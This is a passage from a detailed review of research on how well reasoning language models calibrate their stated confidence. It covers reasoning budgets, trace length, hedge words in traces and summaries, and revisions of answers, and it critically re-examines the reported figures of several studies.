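The evidence that reinforcement learning changed stated confidence itself is better, at least in the 32-billion-parameter pair. Skywork-OR1 solved fewer AIME problems than the model it started from but still had a lower ECE. If both models were overconfident throughout, Skywork-OR1's mean stated confidence was about 0.20 lower. However, AIME supplied only 60 problems, which each model attempted five times. In the 14-billion-parameter pair, DeepCoder's reduction in ECE closely matched its gain in accuracy on every reasoning set (0.120 against 0.110 on AIME, and 0.008 against 0.007 on SuperGPQA). The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning improves calibration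 even outside the domain it trained on, but accuracy explains DeepCoder's gains, so the evidence comes mainly from Skywork-OR1.

The improvement in ranking is harder to attribute to accuracy. On LiveBench, AUROC was 0.556 for Qwen2.5-32B, 0.777 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 0.876 for Skywork-OR1. On SuperGPQA, it differed little across the three models, at 0.644, 0.659 and 0.665 respectively.

On factual questions, fine-tuning on reasoning traces made calibration worse at both 14 and 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning then reversed nearly all of the damage in the 32-billion model but little of it in the 14-billion model, whose ECE on SimpleQA rose from 0.625 to 0.719 after fine-tuning and fell only to 0.705 after reinforcement learning. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated on SimpleQA than DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same company, with an ECE of 0.324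 against 0.515.

Some of the reasoning models' worse calibration could be a selection effect, because the ordinary models declined far more questions and the researchers calculated ECE only from attempted ones. If the ordinary models declined the questions they knew least about, they were scored on an easier set. Across the two factual sets, Qwen2.5-32B declined 2,492 questions, while the reasoning models R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Skywork-OR1 declined 76 and 63.

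Zeng and colleagues therefore also compared the ordinary and reasoning models on questions that both had attempted. At 32 billion parameters, fine-tuning on traces barely changed accuracy on these questions (17.4% before, 17.5% after) but raised ECE from 0.591 to 0.640. So calibration did get worse, but by less than the full results suggest. On the questions that only the reasoning models attempted, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answered 3.7% correctly with an ECE of 0.717, which implies an average stated confidence of about 75%.

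Zeng and colleagues cite earlier results in which OpenAI's o1 declined more factual questions than GPT-4o and was better calibrated. These open models may therefore decline less often because of how developers trained them rather than because of long reasoning itself.

### Long traces often come from hard questions

Zeng and colleagues also sorted traces by length on the two science sets. Longer traces had lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, and confidence fell most clearly for DeepSeek-R1. ECE showed no clear trend below 10,000 tokens. Above that length, ECE rose modestly for the smaller models but stayed lower for DeepSeek-R1, probably because DeepSeek-R1's confidence had fallen further.

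These results don't show that the extra tokens harmed calibration. Suppose a model spends 2,000 tokens on each easy question, gets 90% right and states 0.9 confidence. It spends 12,000 on each hard question, gets 40% right and states 0.6. The long traces have an ECE of 0.2 and the short ones an ECE of 0, but stopping early on the hard questions might have made the model less accurate and even more overconfident. Stated confidence also fell as traces got longer, whereas we would expect it to rise if longer reasoning simply made the model more certain. In the smaller models' longest traces, it didn't fall enough to match accuracy.

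### The same questions with a larger budget

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, directly tested the effect of more reasoning by running Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort on five question sets, four of them multiple-choice. OpenAI's interface offers these levels, and the researchers gave Claude token budgets they estimated to be equivalent.

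According to the abstract, reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but the full results are mixed. Averaged over the two models and five datasets, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% between low and high effort, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5%. If both figures are percentage points, stated confidence rose by about five points, less than accuracy did. On StrategyQA, where accuracy was already high, little changed. SimpleQA was the exception, with a small gain in accuracy and a much larger increase in ECE.

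This pattern makes sense if extra reasoning raises stated confidence whether or not it improves accuracy. On a science problem, the model can use the extra tokens to work out the answer. SimpleQA mostly tests recall of facts, such as dates, and more reasoning won't help if the model hasn't learned the fact.

Mei and colleagues then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every budget. From low to high effort, ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 points for Claude. Accuracy on these questions is zero in every bin, so ECE equals the mean stated confidence, and the rise means that o3-mini became more confident in its wrong answers.

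However, examining only wrong answers makes any general increase in confidence look harmful. If confidence in right answers rose by 15 points over the same range, the model would have become better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The study measured calibration error but not AUROC, so its results can't show whether this separation improved.

The effect of further reasoning also depends on the instruction. Mei and colleagues gave a finished trace to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to reassess the confidence without changing the answer. A neutral request slightly increased average ECE, while prompts to find flaws reduced it. The flaw-finding prompts improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on SimpleQA. But Claude, initially the best calibrated model, became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with a confidence of 0.90 to 0.95 nearly doubled.

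*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested many more reasoning budgets, from 0 to 24,576 tokens, on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers took 300 sentences from reports by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, which labels statements as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. They removed the labels and asked the model to guess them.

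Accuracy was 41.7% without thinking and peaked at 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens. It fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. The model also guessed labels that were too high on average, by 6% without thinking and by 21.3% at 384 tokens. On 1,053 substances and other exposures that an international agency had classified by the strength of evidence that they cause cancer, the overestimate grew from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

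Gemini was judging how sure climate scientists were, and it never gave the probability that its own guess was right. What the paper calls overconfidence is therefore different from the stated confidence that the other studies measure. A model that guesses "high" when the label is "medium" has answered wrongly, but it might have given that guess only a 30% chance of being right. The study does show that a larger budget can make a model worse at judging expert opinion, although the drop in accuracy from peak to trough was 28 sentences out of 300.

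Web search raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy to 88.3%. The reports and their labels are online, so the model may have found the labels themselves. But the comparison fits Mei and colleagues' result on SimpleQA, where the model also lacked information it could not work out by reasoning.

### Does a coherent trace inflate confidence?

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) proposes that more reasoning can worsen calibration because a model settles on a hypothesis early and then writes text consistent with it. In this account, a longer trace contains more of this supporting text, which raises the model's confidence without changing whether its answer is correct.

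The test of this idea used Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, which are instruction-tuned models, not reasoning models. The 47 trick questions included whether "all A are B" and "all B are C" imply that all C are A. Four prompts asked for different amounts of reasoning, from "answer directly" to trying several approaches and checking the work. Each question was run three times per condition, but the larger model completed only the direct-answer condition. In the 8B model's results below, mean confidence is the sum of the paper's figures for accuracy and for the gap between confidence and accuracy.

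| Budget | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Mean confidence | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.493 | 0.954 | 0.044 |
| Light | 0.732 | 0.249 | 0.981 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 0.653 | 0.336 | 0.989 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 0.739 | 0.245 | 0.984 | 0.015 |

The paper bases its claim of calibration drift on the last column, where ECE is worst with light reasoning. If those values describe the same answers as the other columns, they can't be right, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, and every reported ECE is. With no reasoning, for example, ECE should be at least 0.493, but the paper gives 0.044. The single result for the larger model has the same problem.

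The remaining columns contradict the claim in the paper's subtitle that reasoning budgets "induce overconfidence". The gap between confidence and accuracy fell by half, from 0.493 with no reasoning to 0.245 with the heaviest budget. It was larger at the medium budget than at the light one, but the paper reports an effective sample of 40 to 50 valid answers per budget, so that difference could easily be chance. Only 574 of 1,368 responses were usable. As the paper acknowledges, a model may be more likely to leave out a number when it is unsure, which would make the remaining answers look too confident.

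The data don't support the proposed mechanism either. Accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, so the model did not simply stay with its first hypothesis. Mean confidence rose three points from 95%, a starting level that left little room to see any inflation. The paper's example of a persistent error is a wrong answer to a logic question, given with a confidence of 1.0 both without reasoning and with light reasoning, so its confidence could not have increased. The study also never measured how coherent the traces were. The mathematical argument assumes that confidence increases with consistency and that correctness is fixed from the start, and these two assumptions together already imply the conclusion.

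There is better evidence that one-sided reasoning can inflate stated confidence than that longer reasoning does, and a longer trace isn't necessarily more one-sided. When Yoon and colleagues removed alternatives from finished reasoning traces, stated confidence became less accurate.

Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, looked for wording that goes with high confidence. They tested six reasoning models and three ordinary ones on 21,500 multiple-choice questions. They measured confidence as the probability a model gave to its chosen option after its reasoning and the words "So, the answer is", not as a confidence the model stated. They used a regression that drops most predictors to relate this probability to the frequency of phrases of one to five words, and a second to relate the phrases to accuracy.

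For R1-Distill-Qwen, phrases such as "looking options" were associated with higher confidence (the analysis drops common words), and "perhaps", "stuck" and "really stuck" with lower confidence. In the distilled Llama model, "wait" was associated with higher confidence. The second regression, which predicted accuracy, gave zero weight to almost all the phrases listed for these two models, so some wording seems to track confidence without tracking correctness. But a strict penalty on predictors can also produce exact zeros. The list also includes "subtract", "acre" and "km upstream", which suggests that the regression was partly detecting arithmetic questions. The paper's discussion says that "perhaps" raises confidence in both distilled models, but its results give the single word a large negative weight in each.

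To test for causation, the researchers told each model to avoid the five phrases most associated with high confidence, and in a separate run told it to use them. According to the abstract, avoiding them improved calibration "without drops in performance", but while the distilled Llama model's ECE fell from 0.245 to 0.079, its accuracy also fell, from 0.620 to 0.251. Qwen3's ECE fell from 0.198 to 0.166 when it avoided the phrases and to 0.167 when it used them, and its accuracy rose both times. If the phrases themselves caused overconfidence, opposite instructions should not have had almost the same effect. Across the six reasoning models, the instruction to use the phrases raised ECE in three and lowered it in three. The experiment shows that the instructions affect the answers and their probabilities, but it doesn't isolate an effect of the wording.

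### Recent frontier models

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Scale Labs publishes a leaderboard that scores both accuracy and calibration, using the confidence that models state. Its calibration error resembles ECE but squares the gaps, so large ones count for more:

RMS calibration error = √(sum over bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × (accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin)²)

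The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's results as of 1 May 2026. The last column below adds the approximate error each model would have had if it had always stated 100% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 59 |
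| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |

All five models were badly overconfident on these questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did only slightly better than a model that always states complete certainty. GPT-5.4 Pro had almost the same accuracy but a much lower error, most likely because it stated lower confidence.

Newer models mostly reduce their calibration error by answering more questions correctly. An earlier copy of *Humanity's Last Exam*, with results from 18 February 2026, lists GPT-5 Pro at 31.6% accuracy and 49% calibration error. GPT-5.4 Pro's accuracy was 12.7 points higher and its calibration error 11 points lower, about what we would expect if stated confidence had stayed the same. From Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, accuracy rose by less than two points and calibration error went from 46% to 47%.

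Errors in the answer key may exaggerate the problem. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. If the key is wrong, a model that confidently gives the true answer looks overconfident. The leaderboard results cover no model released after 1 May 2026. They also don't vary the reasoning budget, so they can't show whether these models would be better calibrated if they reasoned less.

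### Which findings really conflict?

The clearest conflict is between Zeng and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues on factual questions, because both compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Yoon and colleagues found the reasoning model better calibrated on TriviaQA, while Zeng and colleagues found it worse calibrated on SimpleQA, with an ECE 0.079 higher. Two differences between the experiments probably explain much of this. Zeng and colleagues asked for percentages, and when Yoon and colleagues tested plain numbers, the reasoning model's advantage in ECE nearly disappeared. SimpleQA is also far harder for these models, which answered only 5% to 7% of its questions correctly, compared with about 72% on TriviaQA. A model that rarely states less than 50% confidence can therefore be well calibrated on TriviaQA but not on SimpleQA. Neither difference fully explains why fine-tuning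 on traces raised confidence on questions where accuracy stayed the same, so the TriviaQA result should not be extended to hard factual questions.

Mei and colleagues' results on SimpleQA conflict less directly with the improvement Yoon and colleagues found within traces. A trace may become more informative until the model ends it, while a larger budget makes the model continue after it has run out of relevant knowledge. Yoon and colleagues found no reliable improvement when they extended traces with "Wait", which fits this explanation. However, the two studies used different models, and nobody has yet shown where extra reasoning stops being useful on a given question.

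The other apparent conflicts come from measuring different things. Zeng and colleagues compared reasoning lengths across different questions, Lacombe and colleagues measured guesses about expert opinion, and Ozaki and colleagues used token probabilities. Hiremath and Hiremath asked for stated confidence at several reasoning budgets, but their usable figures suggest less overconfidence with more reasoning.

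## Do hedges in the trace predict a wrong answer?

Hedges modestly predict wrong answers, but a trace with no hedges is more informative than a trace with some. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) found in *SELFDOUBT* that seven models were right 96.1% of the time when their traces contained no hedges, though only a quarter of traces had none. Hard questions produce both hedges and mistakes, which explains part of the link. It is less clear how well hedges separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

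Even if hedges predict wrong answers only modestly, they could be useful, because counting them requires only the text of one trace. Semantic entropy requires many sampled answers, and a probe requires access to the model's activations, which commercial providers don't offer.

### Counting hedges and checks

Pandey and colleagues count hedges and words that signal a check, such as "verify", on the theory that a doubt matters less if the model then tests it. Models phrase their doubts differently, so the method uses two stages to build a separate dictionary for each model.

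The first stage produced a short list of general words. The researchers asked four language models, five times each, for 50 words that an unsure speaker uses, and separately for 50 words that a speaker uses when testing an answer. They kept a word if at least three of the four models gave it in at least three of their five lists. They then converted the words into vectors with an embedding model, which gives similar vectors to words with similar meanings, and chose the ten words closest to each group's average as seeds. The hedge seeds include "possibly", "maybe" and "seems", and the verification seeds include "check", "recheck" and "prove".

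The second stage adapts the dictionary to one model. It takes 90 of the model's traces, without any information about which answers were right, and collects every phrase of one to three words that occurs in at least nine of them. Each phrase g then gets a score:

Δ(g) = cos(g, average of the verification seeds) − cos(g, average of the hedge seeds)

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The researchers put phrases that score far enough above zero in the verification dictionary and those far enough below zero in the hedge dictionary, and dropped the rest. They set the cut-offs separately for each model by inspecting which phrases different cut-offs would include.

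After that, scoring a trace is simple arithmetic:

ratio = number of hedges ÷ (number of verification words + 1)

The added 1 avoids division by zero. A trace with six hedges scores 6/3 = 2 if it has two checks and 6/12 = 0.5 if it has eleven. In the invented trace about the divisors of 360, the seed words match one hedge ("maybe") and one verification word ("check"), so the ratio is 0.5. "Wait" is in neither seed list.

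The ratio counts words, so the empty "let me check that" in the invented trace lowers it as much as a real test would. The verification seeds also include "reassess" and "reevaluate", although the prompt asked for words about concrete tests and not mere reconsideration. The paper doesn't compare the ratio with a plain count of hedges, so we can't tell how much the verification words help predict a wrong answer.

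### What a trace without hedges indicates

Pandey and colleagues scored 5,455 answers from seven models to questions from GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro and the mixed reasoning tasks of Big-Bench Hard. Four models, two from Qwen3 and two from GPT-OSS, gave full traces. The other three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave only summaries.

Of the 1,384 answers without a hedge in the trace, 1,330 were right. The paper's other figures imply an overall accuracy of about 80.5%, which lets us estimate how many of the answers with a hedge in the trace were right.

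| Trace | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 1,330 | 54 |
| At least one hedge | about 3,060 | about 1,010 |

About 95% of the wrong answers had a hedge in the trace, but so did about 70% of the right ones. When a trace contained a hedge, the answer was still right about three times in four. A hedge is therefore weak evidence of a wrong answer, while the absence of hedges is fairly strong evidence of a right one. Trace length may partly explain this, since short traces have fewer chances to contain a hedge and often belong to easy questions. The paper doesn't report results for traces of equal length.

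How often the rule applies depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no hedge in 53.3% of cases, GPT-OSS 120B in 25.7% and Qwen3 4B in 4.3%. Only seven of Gemini's 775 summaries lacked a hedge, and four of those seven accompanied correct answers.

The paper also gives a corrected accuracy of 99.4%. One annotator re-examined the 54 apparent errors and attributed 30 to faulty answer keys or grading and 16 to ambiguous questions, leaving eight real mistakes. Some corrections are plainly fair, such as accepting "False" where the key had "false". But the annotator didn't re-examine the 1,330 answers marked right, some of which may have matched a faulty key. Reviewing just the apparent errors can only raise the accuracy, so the better figure is 96.1%, which the paper also treats as its primary result.

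### How the ratio compares with other signals

Among traces that contain hedges, the size of the ratio also somewhat predicts whether the answer is wrong. The table gives the mean AUROC over 21 runs, one for each combination of model and question set.

| Signal | All 21 runs | Full traces (12) | Summaries (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge-to-verification ratio | 0.751 | 0.767 | 0.729 |
| Stated confidence | 0.745 | 0.748 | 0.742 |
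| Trace length | 0.696 | 0.674 | 0.726 |
| Length and stated confidence | 0.775 | 0.766 | 0.788 |
| Ratio and stated confidence | 0.790 | 0.798 | 0.778 |
| Semantic entropy (ten samples) | 0.741 | 0.757 | 0.720 |

On its own, the ratio ranks answers about as well as stated confidence. Together they do better, which suggests that the trace contains information about errors that the stated number leaves out. To combine them, Pandey and colleagues put both on a common scale and added them:

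score = z(−ratio) + z(stated confidence), where z(x) = (x − mean of x) ÷ standard deviation of x

A trace whose ratio is one standard deviation below average and whose stated confidence is half a standard deviation above average gets a combined score of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. To test how this might work in practice, the researchers accepted every answer whose trace had no hedges, provided that the model had produced enough such traces. They accepted the other answers only if their combined score was above average. In total, they accepted 71% of the answers, and 89.7% of those were right.

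The combined score beat stated confidence alone by 0.044, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). It beat length and stated confidence together by 0.014, which is not significant (p = 0.15), and it did better in only 12 of the 21 runs. These results give developers who already record trace length and stated confidence little reason to expect much from adding hedges. On full traces alone, however, the lead was larger (0.032) and significant.

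The choice of settings probably also makes the ratio look a little better than it is. When the researchers multiplied the dictionary cut-offs by factors between 0.5 and 1.5, the ratio's mean AUROC varied by 0.126, about twenty times its lead over stated confidence. The combined score varied by only 0.025. They also chose ten seeds because that number gave the best combined score on the evaluation questions themselves. Seven other seed counts gave scores between 0.780 and 0.786.

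### Which words go with mistakes?

A fixed list of hedges predicts wrong answers less well. In *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) collected traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models solved about 70% of the 4,428 competition mathematics problems in Omni-MATH and about 9% of 2,088 open-ended questions from Humanity's Last Exam. For each trace, the researchers measured the share of sentences containing a hedge from a list based on studies of human writing.

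On Omni-MATH, the correlation between this share and correctness was −0.24 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.14 for Claude. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was −0.10 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.04 for Claude, and the Claude figure was not significantly different from zero. The strongest of these correlations accounts for about 6% of the variation in correctness. The list included words such as "should", "would", "often" and "quite", which a model can use without expressing doubt about its answer.

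Vanhoyweghen and colleagues then searched the traces for words that went with mistakes, using a simple measure:

relative accuracy = accuracy of responses containing the word ÷ average accuracy on that question set

Relative accuracy is a model's accuracy when a word appears in its trace, divided by its usual accuracy. Averaged over both models and both datasets, it was 0.59 for "complexity", 0.67 for "guess", 0.70 for "stuck" and 0.72 for "hard". For DeepSeek-R1 on Omni-MATH, it was 0.42 for "guess", which means the model was right about 30% of the time when the word appeared, compared with 72.5% overall. Words associated with right answers were much harder to find. Only "so" was consistently associated with higher accuracy, and the researchers attribute that to chance.

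These words express doubt more directly than "would" does, but some of them may predict errors only because they are common in harder types of problems. The 25 words most consistently associated with errors include "positions", "constraints", "combination" and "four", which would fit a counting problem. On Omni-MATH, DeepSeek-R1 solved 58% of the problems in discrete mathematics, which includes counting, compared with 78% of those in algebra.

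The researchers also tested a rule that marks an answer wrong if its trace contains any of the top five words. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The rule scored 0.305 on Omni-MATH and 0.215 on Humanity's Last Exam, while a cut-off based on the model's stated confidence scored 0.065 and 0.085.

That gap probably overstates the advantage of the words. Unlike AUROC, this coefficient depends on the cut-off, and a single cut-off can perform badly even when the ranking is reasonable. The researchers also appear to have chosen the words using all the graded answers, including the ones they later tested on. Hedges and stated confidence were nearly tied in the comparison by Pandey and colleagues, which used AUROC and newer models.

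### Trace length

Wrong answers also tend to come from longer traces. *U-Space* (2026) reports that, with three models pooled, the median trace with a wrong answer was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median trace with a right answer across four benchmarks. The distributions overlapped heavily, so the length of a single trace is a weak predictor of whether its answer is right.

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, propose length as a practical measure of confidence. They report that post-training for reasoning fundamentally changes how length relates to accuracy. One possible explanation is a known bias in GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm used for DeepSeek-R1. Its original version averages the penalty for a wrong solution over the solution's tokens, so each token in a long wrong trace is penalized less. But length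 still predicted errors after Devic and colleagues adjusted for this bias and for problem difficulty.

Length seems to work as a signal even without reasoning training. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares reasoning and non-reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of math problems. The mean AUROC for length was 0.872 for the reasoning models and 0.878 for the non-reasoning models. Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training, had the highest AUROC of the eight models. The researchers had preregistered the opposite prediction. They suggest that length works wherever a task makes some answers much longer than others. If so, Devic and colleagues could still be right about tasks that non-reasoning models answer in a few lines.

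Length also transfers poorly between kinds of question. When the same researchers fitted the signal on one benchmark and applied it to another, AUROC fell in all eight models, by 0.079 to 0.220. Pandey and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Length reached a mean AUROC of 0.75 on GPQA-Diamond, which contains only graduate-level science questions, but 0.65 on Big-Bench Hard, which mixes 27 tasks as different as sorting words and interpreting dates. If one task normally takes far more words than another, trace length may only reflect which task the model was doing.

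Question difficulty also affects whether trace length predicts accuracy. On Omni-MATH, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found that accuracy fell by about 6.2 percentage points for every extra 1,000 words in DeepSeek-R1's traces and by about 3 points in Claude's. On Humanity's Last Exam, length showed no relationship with accuracy. Nearly all of those questions were too hard for both models, so length could do little to distinguish hard questions from easy ones.

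### Do hard questions explain the link?

The main objection to all of these signals is that hard questions cause both hedging and error. In Vanhoyweghen and colleagues' study, the median share of hedged sentences was about 10% on Omni-MATH and about 20% on the much harder Humanity's Last Exam. They acknowledge that the words they found may simply be more common on harder problems.

Differences in question difficulty alone could make hedged answers less accurate than unhedged ones. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions, getting 90% right and hedging on 20%, and 100 hard questions, getting 40% right and hedging on 80%. Suppose also that hedged and unhedged answers are equally accurate within each group. Then 50 of the 100 hedged answers are right (18 easy and 32 hard), compared with 80 of the 100 unhedged answers (72 easy and 8 hard). Hedged answers are 30 points less accurate overall,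 even though hedging doesn't help predict whether an answer is right once the question's difficulty is known.

To separate the two explanations, researchers have to compare right and wrong answers to the same question. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist Separating Difficulty Registration from Deliberation Allocation*, comes close to this with published traces from reasoning models. One set of traces is from H-ARC, in which the solver has to infer the rule behind a visual pattern and apply it to a new grid. The other is from Cortes, a set of yes-or-no questions about relations between things. The regression, in simplified form, is

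markers per 1,000 characters = b × (1 if right, 0 if wrong) + c × log(trace length) + a constant for each model + a constant for each question

The constants remove differences between verbose and terse models and between hard and easy questions, and the length term removes the effect of trace length. b measures the remaining difference between right and wrong answers.

On H-ARC, b was −0.435 (95% confidence interval −0.69 to −0.18), which means that a wrong trace of 10,000 characters would contain about four more markers than a right trace of the same length. On Cortes, b was −0.817, but the interval included zero (−2.45 to 0.82), so there was no reliable difference. Each model made only five to eight mistakes on Cortes, which is too few to show whether the H-ARC result holds there.

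Wang's examples of hedges are "wait", "actually", "hmm" and "let me reconsider", which are revision markers. The result therefore doesn't directly support the dictionaries of Pandey and colleagues, whose seeds are words like "maybe". Stronger self-correction phrases, such as "scratch that", showed no reliable difference in either task.

The control for difficulty is also incomplete. Each model tried each question only once, so the comparison is between a model that solved a puzzle and a different model that failed it. A puzzle may be unusually hard for one of them, and that model may hedge more as a result. A cleaner test would compare right and wrong traces from one model answering the same question many times.

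In Wang's data, whether a longer trace suggests a wrong answer depends partly on the task. Among answers to the same question, traces with correct answers were about 24% shorter than those with wrong answers on H-ARC and 28% shorter on a set of intuitive reasoning problems, but about 36% longer on Cortes.

The objection doesn't matter when any signal of difficulty is useful, such as when a company is deciding which answers a person should check. But if hedges only reflect difficulty, they can't show which of two answers to the same question is better. In that case, estimating difficulty from the question alone might work just as well, as it often did in comparison with Ghosh and colleagues' probes.

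### When the provider shows a summary

Many users never see the full trace, because commercial providers often show a shorter summary instead. The summary's wording depends on the summarising step as well as on the model's reasoning, so it can drop a "maybe" that was in the trace. Its length is only an indirect measure of how long the model worked.

In Pandey and colleagues' data, 35.4% of summaries had no hedge, compared with 17.7% of full traces. When there was no hedge, the answer was right about as often for summaries (96.2%) as for full traces (96.0%). If summarising removed hedges at random, the figure for summaries should have been lower, because some wrong answers would have lost their hedges. But the summaries and full traces came from different models, and Pandey and colleagues didn't score both versions of the same trace, so we can't tell from these figures what effect summarising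 has.

The ratio's lower AUROC on summaries (0.729, against 0.767 on full traces) comes almost entirely from Gemini. The mean for Claude and Grok alone is 0.762. The researchers attribute Gemini's results to its very compressed summaries, which gave the method few phrases to use. Gemini's cut-off for hedges may also have contributed. It was 0.05, against 0.08 to 0.20 for the other models, and a low cut-off lets more neutral phrases into the dictionary. This could be why almost every Gemini summary seemed to contain a hedge.

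A provider can also change how it writes summaries without changing the model behind them. Anyone using hedges in summaries to filter answers would then need to rebuild the dictionary and check the accuracy again. Pandey and colleagues did not test how accurate their method remains when the summary style changes.

### Hedges in the final answer

Most readers see only the final answer, and hedges there are a weaker signal. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete form and a form missing the key reference. For example, one complete question asked which tribe Geronimo belonged to as a chief, while its incomplete form asked only "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters then coded the wording of the answers.

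Hedges predicted a wrong answer only weakly (AUROC 0.56). The models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. When they were wrong, they hedged only slightly more often if the question left out its key reference (27.3%) than if it was complete (22.3%). They asked for clarification or declined to answer in about a third of the incomplete cases and mostly answered the rest as if nothing were missing.

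The gap between 0.56 and the 0.751 of the trace ratio exaggerates the difference between traces and answers. Sadi and colleagues used a three-level code that put almost every answer in one of two levels, whereas the ratio can take many values. For a signal that is only present or absent,

AUROC = ½ + (share of wrong answers with the signal − share of right answers with it) ÷ 2

For the final answers, this gives ½ + (0.247 − 0.111)/2, or about 0.57. The approximate counts of traces with and without a hedge give about 0.63. Traces are still more informative by this rough measure, but much of the ratio's advantage comes from counting the hedges rather than checking whether any appear.

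The two studies also differ in what they count as a hedge. Sadi and colleagues coded "likely" as qualified, not hedged, while Pandey and colleagues use it as a hedge seed. The raters agreed only moderately on the wording at first (Cohen's kappa 0.498, where 1 is perfect agreement) and agreed fully only after rereading the definitions and rescoring. The models were told to answer concisely and ran with thinking turned off or at the lowest reasoning setting, so models that reason at length might hedge differently in their answers.

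Models may express more of their doubt when asked to explain their answers. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro label what teachers said in mathematics lessons and briefly justify each label. Explanations of wrong labels were five times more likely to contain hedges such as "might" and "could". However, these were short justifications, not reasoning traces. Difficulty may again explain part of the link, since an ambiguous remark is harder both to label and to justify firmly.

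Which hedge a model uses seems to matter less than whether it hedges at all. For each of 13 models, Liu and Cohan ranked hedges by the model's confidence in the sentences containing them, then compared the rankings across tasks. For Qwen3-32B, the rankings correlated at 0.88 when they included unhedged sentences as a category, but at only 0.27 when they didn't. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 without that category. For these models, if "probably" signals more confidence than "possibly" on one task, readers can't assume that it does on another.

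## Does reconsidering improve the answer?

When reasoning models reconsider, they mostly confirm the answer they already have, and continuing after a first answer raises accuracy by only a few points. Traces in which a model changes course are less accurate than others, but that doesn't show that the change does harm, since there is more reason to change course when something has gone wrong. Experiments that remove reconsideration give conflicting results. Banning words such as "Wait" barely lowers some models' accuracy, while training a model on traces that express no doubt can cut its accuracy by nearly half.

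### Traces that change course

DeepSeek's report on R1 drew attention to moments when a model writes something like "Wait" and then reworks its approach. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) examined more than a million traces to find out how often this happens and whether it helps. Most came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that they trained with GRPO separately on mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the solver slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one of them. For each task, 20 successive versions of the model answered every question eight times at each of four temperature settings, which control how random the sampling is.

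A trace counted as having a shift only if it contained a cue such as "wait" and a real change of plan followed. GPT-4o judged this, defaulting to no shift. On 20 traces, its labels agreed well with the majority of human raters (Cohen's kappa 0.79), but pairs of raters agreed with each other only moderately (0.42), so what counts as a change of plan is partly subjective. By this definition, 6.31% of all traces had a shift.

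When the small model's three tasks are combined, traces with a shift were right 2.57% of the time and traces without one were right 16.44% of the time. Most of that gap comes from combining the tasks.

| Task | Traces | With a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 320,000 | 2.65% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Crosswords | 83,200 | 1.22% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
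| Rush Hour | 320,000 | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

About five in six traces with a shift come from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solves, whether or not it shifts. Even if shifts made no difference within any task, traces with a shift would therefore be right only about 5.2% of the time. The mix of tasks accounts for about 11 of the 14 percentage points in the combined gap.

In mathematics alone, the gap is 18 points, partly because the model changes course more often on problems it finds hard. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro therefore compared attempts at the same problem, using a regression with a constant for each problem, and the gap shrank to 8.3 points. The same method gave gaps of 8.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 5.3 points for Llama 3.1-8B.

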